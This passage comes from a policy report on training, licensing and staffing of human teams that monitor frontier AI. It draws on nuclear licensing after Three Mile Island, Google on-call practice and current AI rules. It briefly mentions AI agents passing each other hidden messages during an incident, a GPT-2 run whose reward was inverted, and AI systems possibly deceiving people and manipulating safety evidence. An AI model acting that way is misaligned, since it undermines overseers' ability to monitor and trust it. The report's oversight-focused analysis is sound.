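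Emergency pumps started automatically and would have kept the reactor core covered with water. But a gauge showed a high water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, and the operators had learned never to let that tank fill up, so they cut back the emergency water. The level was misleading because steam was forming elsewhere in the system. Without enough water to cover it, about half of the core melted.

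That October, the Kemeny commission reported that the operators' training was greatly deficient. It covered normal running reasonably well but serious accidents too little. The simulator they had practised on could not show the pressuriser level rising while the pressure fell, which was what they faced in the accident. Yet the training programme met the NRC's standards, and the plant's candidates had scored above the national average in their licence exams, which also covered serious accidents too little.

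Someone outside the plant had the missing knowledge. In 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake after a similar valve stuck open, but their reactor was at low power and wasn't damaged. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned colleagues in a memo and asked for clear instructions to operators. When the Three Mile Island accident happened thirteen months later, the crew still hadn't received those instructions. The early warnings at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in stalled in much the same way.

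The NRC's special inquiry, published in 1980, placed more of the blame on management than on equipment. That year the NRC began to require a senior operator in the control room whenever the reactor was not fully shut down. Each site therefore needed at least two senior operators, so that one could stay in the control room while the shift supervisor walked around the plant. The NRC also required a shift technical advisor with engineering training who could help the crew understand an unusual event.

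The present minimum crew rule followed in July 1983. The NRC had already written most of the rule's requirements into individual plants' operating limits, so it expected the rule to have little further effect. It had chosen the minimum crew sizes using analyses of operators' tasks and a survey of practice at American and foreign plants. In 1987 the NRC rewrote Part 55 and made simulators a normal part of the licence test.

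The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979. Its staff and experts borrowed from other companies inspect plants, circulate lessons from near misses and review training programmes, which an associated board must accredit. Circulating lessons dealt with the Davis-Besse problem, because one company's near miss now becomes training material for the others.

### Whether the changes made plants safer

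American plants became much more reliable after 1979. Industry figures show that unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to between one and two by the early 1990s. No American commercial reactor has had a core meltdown since 1979.

Better training probably contributed, but the plants changed too. Companies fitted more direct indicators of relief valve position, displays that gathered the most important readings in one place, and instruments that warned when cooling water was close to boiling. Any of these might have helped the 1979 crew without any extra training. Maintenance also improved, and fewer equipment failures mean fewer automatic shutdowns even if operators are no better.

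The NRC imposed most of the changes on the whole industry within a few years, so no group of similar plants was left under the old rules. Serious accidents are also too rare to compare. If the risk of a meltdown had been one in 2,000 per reactor each year, 100 reactors would have had a 37% chance of going 20 years without one, even if nothing had improved. But plants acquired their own simulators at different times, so comparing operators' errors just before and after each simulator arrived would be more informative than the national trend.

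There is better evidence that licences alone are not enough. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The operators had passed their licensing tests, and the control room had the required number of them.

### Smaller crews for new reactors

Some new reactors are designed to stay cool after a failure without human action, so they may need a smaller crew than traditional reactors do. In March 2026 the NRC adopted Part 53, a set of licensing rules that companies can choose instead of the older ones (Campbell, 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*). An applicant under Part 53 proposes its own crew, and the NRC decides whether the proposal is good enough.

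The staffing evidence a company must provide depends on how much the plant relies on people. If operators have to act to keep an accident under control, the company must show that it has enough of them, in the right positions and with the right qualifications, for every mode of operation. The eCFR requires the company to support this with human factors analyses and assessments, which examine whether people can do the tasks in the time available. Plants that can control an accident without operator action can use a simpler type of operator licence.

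Canada has long worked out minimum crews in a similar way. Dolecki and McRobbie explain in *Minimum Shift Complement* that a Canadian plant must show its crew could control, cool and contain the reactor after any credible event. The British staffing test for chemical plants also starts from specific emergencies.

The NRC approved one much smaller crew before Part 53 existed. In 2021 it accepted a plan from NuScale, an American reactor designer, for three licensed operators to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room. NuScale's earlier plan called for six operators. The company had tested crews in demanding simulator scenarios to show that they could cope.

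Relative to electricity produced, going from four people for one reactor to three for 12 cuts the crew by only about a quarter, because 12 NuScale reactors together produce about as much as one large conventional reactor. No plant of this design has started up yet, and simulator crews know that something is about to go wrong. Hawley's warning that Patriot crews got too little practice from routine shifts applies here too.

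The NRC is now loosening its rules for existing plants too, under a May 2025 executive order to revise nearly all its regulations. In September 2026 it proposed more flexibility in licensing control room staff, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). In June, according to the law firm Pillsbury, it had proposed letting plants replace the normal limits on working hours with other fatigue controls for up to 60 days if outside conditions trap staff on site. A plant cut off by a hurricane can't send its crew home, but 60 days is a long time for them to work without the normal limits.

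The agency has to judge these smaller crews while losing its own experienced staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

### Would licences work for AI staff?

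For AI teams, the main attraction of this system is that a plant can't expand until it has enough trained people. Covering four posts around the clock takes about 17 operators working 40 hours a week, or 20 if one crew in six is always in training. If 10% leave each year and a fifth of trainees fail, the plant always needs about four people in a 20-month licence class. To open an identical second reactor, it needs another 25 trainees. For a while it would have 29 trainees and 20 licensed operators, or about 1.5 newcomers for each experienced person. But none of the trainees could run a reactor unsupervised, and the second reactor would stay off until enough of them had passed.

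An AI company can hire hundreds of people and give them access the same week. Under a licence rule, it could still hire them, but it could not start another large training run or open another monitoring desk until enough of the new hires had qualified.

Licensing suits reactors better than it suits AI systems. A plant may run for 60 years with much the same equipment, so two years of training stays useful for a whole career. A frontier AI company may replace its main model several times in those two years. Reactor operators also have a well-defined set of controls and a long list of known faults to practise, but nobody at OpenAI could have written an exam question about agents leaving each other messages in a software store before somebody had seen them do it.

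A bad exam could do harm, because managers might trust people who had passed it. Three Mile Island's operators had above-average scores on their licensing exams. AI evaluation also lacks the decades of experience that the nuclear industry drew on to write its tests, and the people best able to write an exam for AI evaluators mostly work for the companies whose staff would take it. Large companies could afford the training more easily than small ones, and might welcome a rule that kept rivals out.

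Licensing staff for particular tasks would address some of these objections. Waymo already certifies its remote agents by type of request. A frontier AI company could require separate licences to change a system prompt, respond to incidents or decide on a release, and each could expire when a new model changed the task. The exam for the new model would cover only the differences. If a new model arrived every four months and requalifying took two weeks, staff would spend six weeks a year on it, or 12% of their time. A nuclear operator on a six-crew rota spends about 17%, so frequent model changes wouldn't make the time required excessive.

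Unforeseen failures are harder to deal with, but nuclear plants partly solved this problem by adopting emergency procedures based on symptoms. Before 1979, operators generally had to work out what had broken before they could choose the right procedure. Now a crew can respond to falling pressure or rising temperature without knowing the cause. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alarms is similar, since responders can pause a run without knowing what set off the alarm. An examiner can test whether someone follows that rule even in a scenario nobody has seen before.

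Incident response is probably the best place to start licensing. Alarms are frequent, a company can replay old ones with the outcome hidden, and a wrong answer is usually easy to recognise afterwards. Changes to system prompts would suit licensing too, because a candidate can predict what an edit will do and then run it on a test copy. Release decisions would be harder to examine, because they are few and experts may still disagree about them years later. An exam could check whether a candidate knows the release thresholds and how much evidence they require, but could hardly measure judgment.

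A minimum-crew rule for a chatbot should not shut down the whole service whenever someone falls ill, since many people may depend on it. Nuclear rules vary with what the plant is doing. A shut-down reactor needs fewer operators, and while a crew loads fuel, a senior operator must supervise directly and have no other duties. An AI company could likewise keep an established model running with a small crew but require a qualified responder with no other duties during a dangerous test. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to delay its hacking tests if no qualified responder was free on July 7, 2026.

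A personal licence might also make it easier for staff to refuse an unsafe order. Nuclear operators can lose their licences for breaking the rules, which gives them a personal reason to refuse when a manager presses them to do so. But the licence also expires when the job ends, so an employer can end it by firing the operator. Devin Kim says that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns, and if he had held a licence of this kind, he would have lost it too.

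## Rules and practices proposed for AI teams

Nobody needs a licence to test, change or monitor a frontier AI model, whereas a nuclear plant can't run a reactor without enough licensed operators. Several laws, standards and company policies now deal with the competence of AI staff, mostly in general terms. Almost none sets staffing levels or covers what happens when an expert leaves. More practical methods come from companies that keep large websites running and from research on organisations such as aircraft carriers.

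### What the rules cover

The main public rules are the European Union's AI Act, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. NIST, the US standards agency, has a risk framework, and ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own policies, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

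| Rule or policy | Applies to | Number of staff | Training and competence | Succession and handover | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Organisations that make or use AI systems | Not specified | Support for staff's AI literacy | Not specified | In force; weakened in July |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Makers and users of high-risk systems | Two people to confirm some biometric matches | Overseers need competence, training and authority | Not specified | Delayed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
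| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable models | "Appropriate" resources, no figure | Qualified evaluation teams | Defined responsibilities, but no successors | Optional; the duties behind it are in force |
| White House accord | Six companies | An internal team of any size | Not specified | Not specified | Voluntary; first deadline December 31 |
| NIST framework | Anyone who adopts it | Not specified | Training and assessed proficiency | Documented roles | Available, voluntary |
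| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations seeking certification | Enough resources, no figure | Evidence of each person's competence | Documented roles | Available, voluntary |
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | "Sufficient resources", no figure | None in the governance section | No deputy for the responsible officer | In effect, voluntary |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Google DeepMind | No figure in its risk process | Lessons from incidents can feed into training | No deputies in its risk process | In effect, voluntary |

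California's rules for robotaxi remote assistance are stricter than most of these, since they include training and licensing requirements.

### The AI Act

From February 2025, Article 4 of the EU AI Act required organisations that make or use AI to do their best to ensure that staff had enough "AI literacy", the knowledge to use AI in an informed way. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty on July 27, 2026. Organisations must now take measures to help their staff develop AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The legislators explained that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular. A company could probably comply by giving a new engineer an online course the day before giving him access to a chatbot's system prompt.

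Articles 14 and 26 are stricter, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires the maker to design the system so that a person can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, avoid trusting it too readily, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. If the system identifies people remotely, such as by their faces, two such people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Neither article sets any other staffing number, such as how many people must be on a shift.

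An overseer's authority to stop an AI system matters as much as their training. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, warn that companies can put a person in charge of an automated system mainly to have someone to blame, and give the operator in Uber's fatal crash as an example. A well-trained overseer who can't stop the system is in a similar position.

Neither article applies yet. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU has postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Systems on the market before December 2, 2027 are exempt until someone substantially modifies them. Even once the articles apply, they will not cover much of the work discussed in this report. A general chatbot such as Grok is not high-risk in itself, and driverless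 cars come under vehicle approval rules.

The Act's closest equivalent to a handover rule applies between companies. When one company takes over legal responsibility for another's high-risk system, for example by substantially modifying it, the original maker normally has to supply documentation and technical access. Since July 2026, the text has specifically listed known limitations and failure modes as part of what the maker must supply. An evaluator who inherits a colleague's tests needs the same information but has no legal right to it.

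### The code of practice

The code of practice applies more directly to frontier AI companies. They don't have to follow it, but it gives them a recognised way to meet duties that the AI Act already imposes. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on August 2, 2026, according to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Independent experts led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the *Safety & Security Chapter*, and Meta refused to sign.

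Under Commitment 8, a company must define who oversees severe risks, who manages them, who monitors that management and who checks it independently. Its board must ensure these people have suitable resources, including staff, information and computing power. Under the standard arrangement, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. OpenAI has put Mia Glaese in charge of both research and safety, so it would need to give the monitoring job to someone else or show that another arrangement works.

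The commitment also covers "risk culture". A company can show that its culture is healthy with evidence such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. Surveys at OpenAI before and after the October dismissals would have helped to show whether the dismissals discouraged people from speaking up.

An appendix to the code has the most specific competence requirement in any of these documents. Evaluators might qualify by holding a relevant doctorate, having designed a widely used test, or having worked in the field for three years. They should also get enough time, and under the code 20 working days is adequate for most tests. METR (2025) has turned the code into a template for companies, with separate headings for qualified evaluation teams and adequate resources.

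These minimums are useful, but they cover only general expertise. A newcomer could meet all of them and still not know that some ExploitGym tasks were impossible. The code would be stronger if it also required evaluators to show that they know the faults of the tests they inherit.

### The White House accord

The accord has four layers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies control and monitor their models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks them too, and an independent board committee oversees all of this. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements.

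Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since accepted. By December 31, 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each must set minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a meeting of its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

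A company could meet the December deadline by moving two people from another department. xAI's safety team had about two people in 2025. The internal standards due in January would be a natural place to specify how many qualified people must be on duty and what they must hand over, but the companies haven't promised to include either. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or testing method, so some auditors might examine staffing closely and others not at all.

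### Voluntary standards

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) lists outcomes that any organisation can adopt. One is that staff and partners receive enough risk management training to do their jobs. Another is that the organisation defines, assesses and documents its operators' proficiency. To achieve the second, a company has to test people as well as train them, but it chooses the test and the pass mark.

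ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is similar, except that outside auditors can certify a company against it. The company decides what competence each job requires, makes sure people have it, checks whether any training worked and keeps the evidence. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate.

A certificate doesn't prove that the company set itself a demanding standard, but the audit for it could expose missing records. At Boeing, an auditor who asked for evidence that people were competent to open door plugs would probably have discovered how few were.

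### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind require of themselves

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, gives many duties to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. This officer approves relevant decisions on development and release, handles reports of violations and monitors whether the policy has enough resources. The governance section doesn't provide for a deputy, set a team size or require training. A company that releases models every few months needs someone ready to make these decisions if the officer falls ill or resigns.

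Anthropic has some protection against losing one person's knowledge because it shares its complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can learn the reasons behind a decision. Until July, it had promised the complete reports to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a version with a few redactions. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grew. Two hundred people would be less than 4% of its September headcount, so it matters whether they include the likely successors.

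The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to developing internal safety procedures for incidents. The current governance section has no such commitment, though the procedures may still exist. Anthropic does promise that an outside party will review about once a year whether the company followed the policy's main procedures.

Google DeepMind's framework specifies even less. Internal and external experts help to assess a model "as needed", and an unnamed "governance function" can approve certain limited releases. The description of the risk process gives no team sizes or qualifications. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, added a governance section about one page long. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by Frontier Risk, describes this section as thin but the update as an improvement overall. Under OpenAI's Preparedness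 Framework, the Safety Advisory Group should at least be able to continue if it loses one member.

### How Google prepares engineers for on-call duty

Software companies have had to solve a similar problem because their services can fail at any hour. An engineer who is "on call" must respond when an alarm goes off, often alone and at night. Google engineers described how they prepare newcomers for this in *Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book edited by Betsy Beyer and colleagues.

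A newcomer starts with a learning checklist. For each part of the system, it lists the documents to read, a colleague to talk to and questions she should be able to answer. She corrects any outdated instructions she finds. She also reads postmortems, which are written accounts of past failures that focus on causes instead of blame.

Newcomers then rehearse with old incidents. A colleague picks an incident and describes the first alarm, and the newcomer says what she would check. The colleague tells her what she would see, and they continue until she solves the problem or runs out of ideas. Google calls this exercise the "Wheel of Misfortune".

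The newcomer then shadows an experienced engineer, receiving copies of real alarms without having to deal with them. Some teams later reverse the roles, so that the newcomer takes charge while the experienced engineer diagnoses each problem independently and steps in if the newcomer needs help.

The book also recommends at least eight engineers for a team in one place if two people are always on call for a week at a time, so that each is on call one week in four. Each person should handle at most about two incidents in a 12-hour shift, because fixing, investigating and writing up an incident takes about six hours on average. A company could treat a higher number as a sign, well before a disaster, that a monitoring team is too small.

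When someone new takes over an incident, the outgoing leader says, "You're now the incident commander, okay?" The outgoing leader stays until the new leader has clearly accepted, and everyone else working on the incident is told who is in charge. On the USS John S. McCain, neither the helmsman nor the sailor beside him realised that control of the steering had passed between them.

Google's account describes good practice, but it isn't an experiment and doesn't compare engineers trained this way with others. A website that goes down is also usually easier to notice than a model that has begun to behave badly in subtle ways. Rehearsal and supervised work are still sensible because, as in nuclear plants, real emergencies are too rare to learn from.

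### From first day to sole responsibility

Suppose an engineer with ten years' experience elsewhere joins a team that monitors a chatbot around the clock. On her first day she can read the logs but can't suspend an account, edit the system prompt or silence an alarm. The software enforces these limits, just as Waymo's software limits what its remote agents can do.

The newcomer spends three weeks on a checklist of 30 questions. One is why a certain alarm is normal on a Monday but not on a Thursday. A colleague explains, and they write the answer down. If nobody can answer a question, the team has found a gap in its knowledge.

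In weeks four to seven she shadows the person on duty. When an alarm arrives, she writes down what she would do before she sees her colleague's decision. In weeks eight to eleven she decides and the colleague watches. Throughout the twelve weeks she also rehearses one old incident a week, including some where the right decision was to stop a test without proof of danger.

The rehearsals are essential. If a serious alarm occurs once a fortnight at random times and she works 40 of the 168 hours in a week, she has about a 39% chance of seeing none during her eight weeks at the desk.

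In week twelve she takes a test on 50 past cases with the outcomes hidden, and she must get 45 right. The number of cases matters because someone who judges only 80% of cases correctly would pass a 20-case test with the same 90% pass mark about one time in five, but the 50-case test only about one time in 20. The team should fail her for certain mistakes, such as ignoring an obvious sign of a break-in, whatever her total score.

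She can then work alone, at first in the daytime while colleagues are nearby. Before each shift she goes through the open problems with the person going off shift and repeats the important ones in her own words. Her qualification lasts until a new model arrives, when she takes a shorter test.

The same checklist can help when someone leaves. Each question has two named experts, and if one resigns, the other has to teach a replacement before the resignation takes effect. A company can't always count on a notice period (OpenAI walked Tomek Korbak out of the building), but it doesn't need one if each question has two experts.

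### High-reliability organisations

After the Three Mile Island accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that catastrophes were unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems. Other researchers then studied organisations that seemed to avoid them, including nuclear plants, power grids and aircraft carriers. They called these "high-reliability organisations". Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, summarised their five main habits:

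1. They study every known failure and near miss, and worry that they aren't looking hard enough when nothing goes wrong.
2. They consider several explanations for an event. They hire people with different backgrounds, rotate them between jobs and keep retraining them.
3. A small group always has a detailed understanding of what the system is doing.
4. Teams practise dealing with surprises, including by forming new groups at short notice.
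5. Anyone can halt operations. News of an anomaly spreads through the whole organisation, in the hope that it reaches someone with the right expertise.

The fifth habit might have brought the agents' message board to the attention of the people leading OpenAI's response in July. Job rotation is harder to recommend. John Hawley thought the Army moved Patriot crews to other jobs before they became proficient.

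Aircraft carriers seem to keep flight operations highly reliable even though sailors constantly move on. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts called this the "paradox of high turnover" in 1987. They thought that endless retraining kept people alert and that sailors carried good ideas from one ship to another. But the comparison with AI teams is limited, because a carrier also spends months exercising before it deploys, and the Navy doesn't redesign the ship every few months.

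Dietterich concluded that designers should build AI systems that work with people as a reliable team, for example by sending a problem to the person best able to solve it. He also concluded that nobody should use AI where the surrounding organisation can't be reliable. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events and got 2,451 false alarms and 234 correct matches. Officers could carefully check this average of 179 alarms per event, but a lone officer facing an armed suspect couldn't check an alarm that carefully.

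Third, he proposed that AI should watch the human team for problems such as overconfidence or reduced attention, and halt operations if it finds them. This could help a tired night shift, as long as the AI isn't the model the team is monitoring.

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside applied the same research to frontier companies in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They want companies to appoint a chief risk officer and an internal audit team, have outsiders attack a system before release, widen access in stages and plan for incidents. They favour several layers of defence, because one layer can catch what another misses.

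The layers help more if they fail independently. If three checks each catch 90% of dangerous changes, one in 1,000 gets through when they fail independently, but one in ten gets through when all three miss the same changes. Kroll and colleagues criticise older safety models for treating failures as random. This criticism is especially relevant to a fast-growing company, where the engineer who makes a change, the reviewer and the monitor may all have joined in the same month and be unaware of the same danger.

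An early accident at OpenAI shows why the people closest to a problem should be able to stop the work. In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues described training a version of GPT-2, an early language model, on people's ratings of its text. A coding error made the system reward what it should have punished. The raters followed their instructions and gave sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed only once it had finished. They suggested a mechanism, like the cord on Toyota's assembly lines, that would have let any rater stop the training.

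### Whether a safety culture can be installed

Kroll and colleagues agree with many of these practices but doubt that a company can simply adopt them. They cite the sociologist Susan Silbey, who objected that engineers treat culture like an operating system to install. In her view, an organisation's culture grows out of its history and who has power in it. An official right to object achieves little if staff remember that the last person who used it was punished.

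Appointing an official critic has the same weakness. Experiments have found that a person who plays devil's advocate has limited influence because colleagues know the disagreement isn't sincere. Sincere critics can also be overruled, as in 1986, when managers launched the space shuttle Challenger despite experts' repeated warnings about cold weather, and it exploded. Kroll and colleagues conclude that critics need independence, protection and some real influence over the decision.

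The original researchers chose organisations that already had good safety records, so their studies can't show that the five habits caused those records. A carrier or a nuclear plant can also afford more spare staff and practice time than most companies.

But a company that can't create aculture can still introduce a rule. Google's engineers use an "error budget", which limits how long a service may be unavailable. A limit of 0.1% allows about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up its budget, the team delays new features until it is reliable again. Kroll and colleagues attribute the method's success to managers committing themselves in advance. A manager can usually overrule the limit, but has to explain the decision afterwards.

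A similar rule for staffing could, for example, require eight people to hold a current qualification to monitor a new model before it goes to customers. Someone could still overrule the rule, but would have to do so openly, and a junior engineer would not have to win an argument about safety on release day.

### Scarce experts and faster competitors

The people who could train newcomers are also the people companies most need for other work, and regulators need them too. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and described the market for such talent as "extremely tight". Six companies must hire auditors by December 31, and those auditors will need similar staff.

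The worked example gives an idea of the cost. Suppose the newcomer takes up 20 hours of colleagues' time for the checklist, 12 for the rehearsals, 20 during shadowing and 160 while a colleague watches her work. That is about 210 hours. If an experienced person works 1,800 hours a year, the share of their time that goes into onboarding depends heavily on growth:

| Newcomers per experienced person | Hours per experienced person | Share of the year |
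|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 (15% turnover, no growth) | 35 | 2% |
| 1.1 (OpenAI's reported plan, 15% turnover) | 231 | 13% |
| 2.2 (Anthropic, year to September 2026, 15% turnover) | 462 | 26% |

A team of ten experienced people who each spend at most 10% of their time on onboarding can train eight newcomers a year. If no one leaves, the team could grow by 80% in a year and still train everyone carefully. A shortage of experts is a good reason to slow hiring that exceeds that rate, but not to skip the training.

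Companies also worry that careful developers will fall behind. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. It therefore doesn't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone. Google DeepMind makes a similar point about safeguards that do little good unless every company adopts them.

That argument is much stronger for a long pause than for 210 hours of training. The cost is also highest for the companies with the most newcomers, which need the training most. Small companies have a stronger objection, since designing a course and test costs about as much for five people as for 50. They could share courses on general skills and write only the parts about their own systems.

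At least one AI company has taken a costly precaution despite competition. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30, 2026, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. It is too early to know whether rivals will gain from this. A rule binding all AI companies would remove some of the competitive pressure, at least among companies in the same country.

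### Compliance on paper

Companies can easily certify people who are not competent. At Texas City, a trainee initialled the step confirming that there were enough staff because someone told him to. Kroll and colleagues warn that documentation can become a ritual that hides risks, especially when managers treat a complete file as proof of safety.

An auditor can make this harder by testing the people on duty. She could pick three names from next week's rota and give each person an old incident with the outcome hidden. She could set off a harmless test alarm at 3 a.m. and measure how soon someone with the authority to act responds. After a shift change, she could check whether the arriving monitor knows about every open problem. A company could prepare for these checks, but most of the preparation would be training it should already be doing.

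### If AI does the work

AI systems already do much of the monitoring and coding, and they will do more. A company might reasonably ask why it should spend twelve weeks teaching an engineer to diagnose a problem that a model can diagnose in seconds.

AI can help newcomers perform better. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). An AI assistant that suggested replies increased the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced agents gained about 30%, while the most experienced worked only slightly faster and their quality fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it.

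The tool had learned from past conversations, including those of the best agents, and seems to have passed on some of those agents' tacit knowledge. Agents also appeared to learn from it, because those who had used it kept some of their improvement when it stopped working. A similar tool could help with routine alarms, which are frequent and have many recorded examples, as in customer support, but it would have few examples of rare failures to learn from.

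People can also finish a task with AI without learning how to do it. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this at Anthropic in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They randomly assigned 52 software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant weren't significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, which is a large part of a monitor's job. The experiment was small and measured learning from one short session. A better assistant would probably make people faster, but it could leave them with less practice.

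In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, engineers who asked the assistant to explain the concepts tended to do better than those who let it write the code. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a 2025 experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish school students. Students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse in a later exam without it than students who had never had one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. During onboarding, a monitoring team could set its assistant to ask newcomers for their own diagnosis before giving one.

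AI assistance can also add to the work of experienced staff. Feiyang Xu and colleagues (2025) studied open-source projects after the arrival of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Less experienced contributors produced more, but their code needed more rework. Core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own. Today's models make fewer mistakes than early Copilot but write far more code, so the total amount of checking may not have fallen.

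A company also has to plan for times when it can't trust the AI. Anthropic recognises in its policy that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind its risk assessments while being able to deceive people and manipulate the evidence. If that happens, someone has to judge the evidence without relying on the same model. Monitoring teams should therefore run some rehearsals with the assistant switched off, for experienced staff as well as newcomers.
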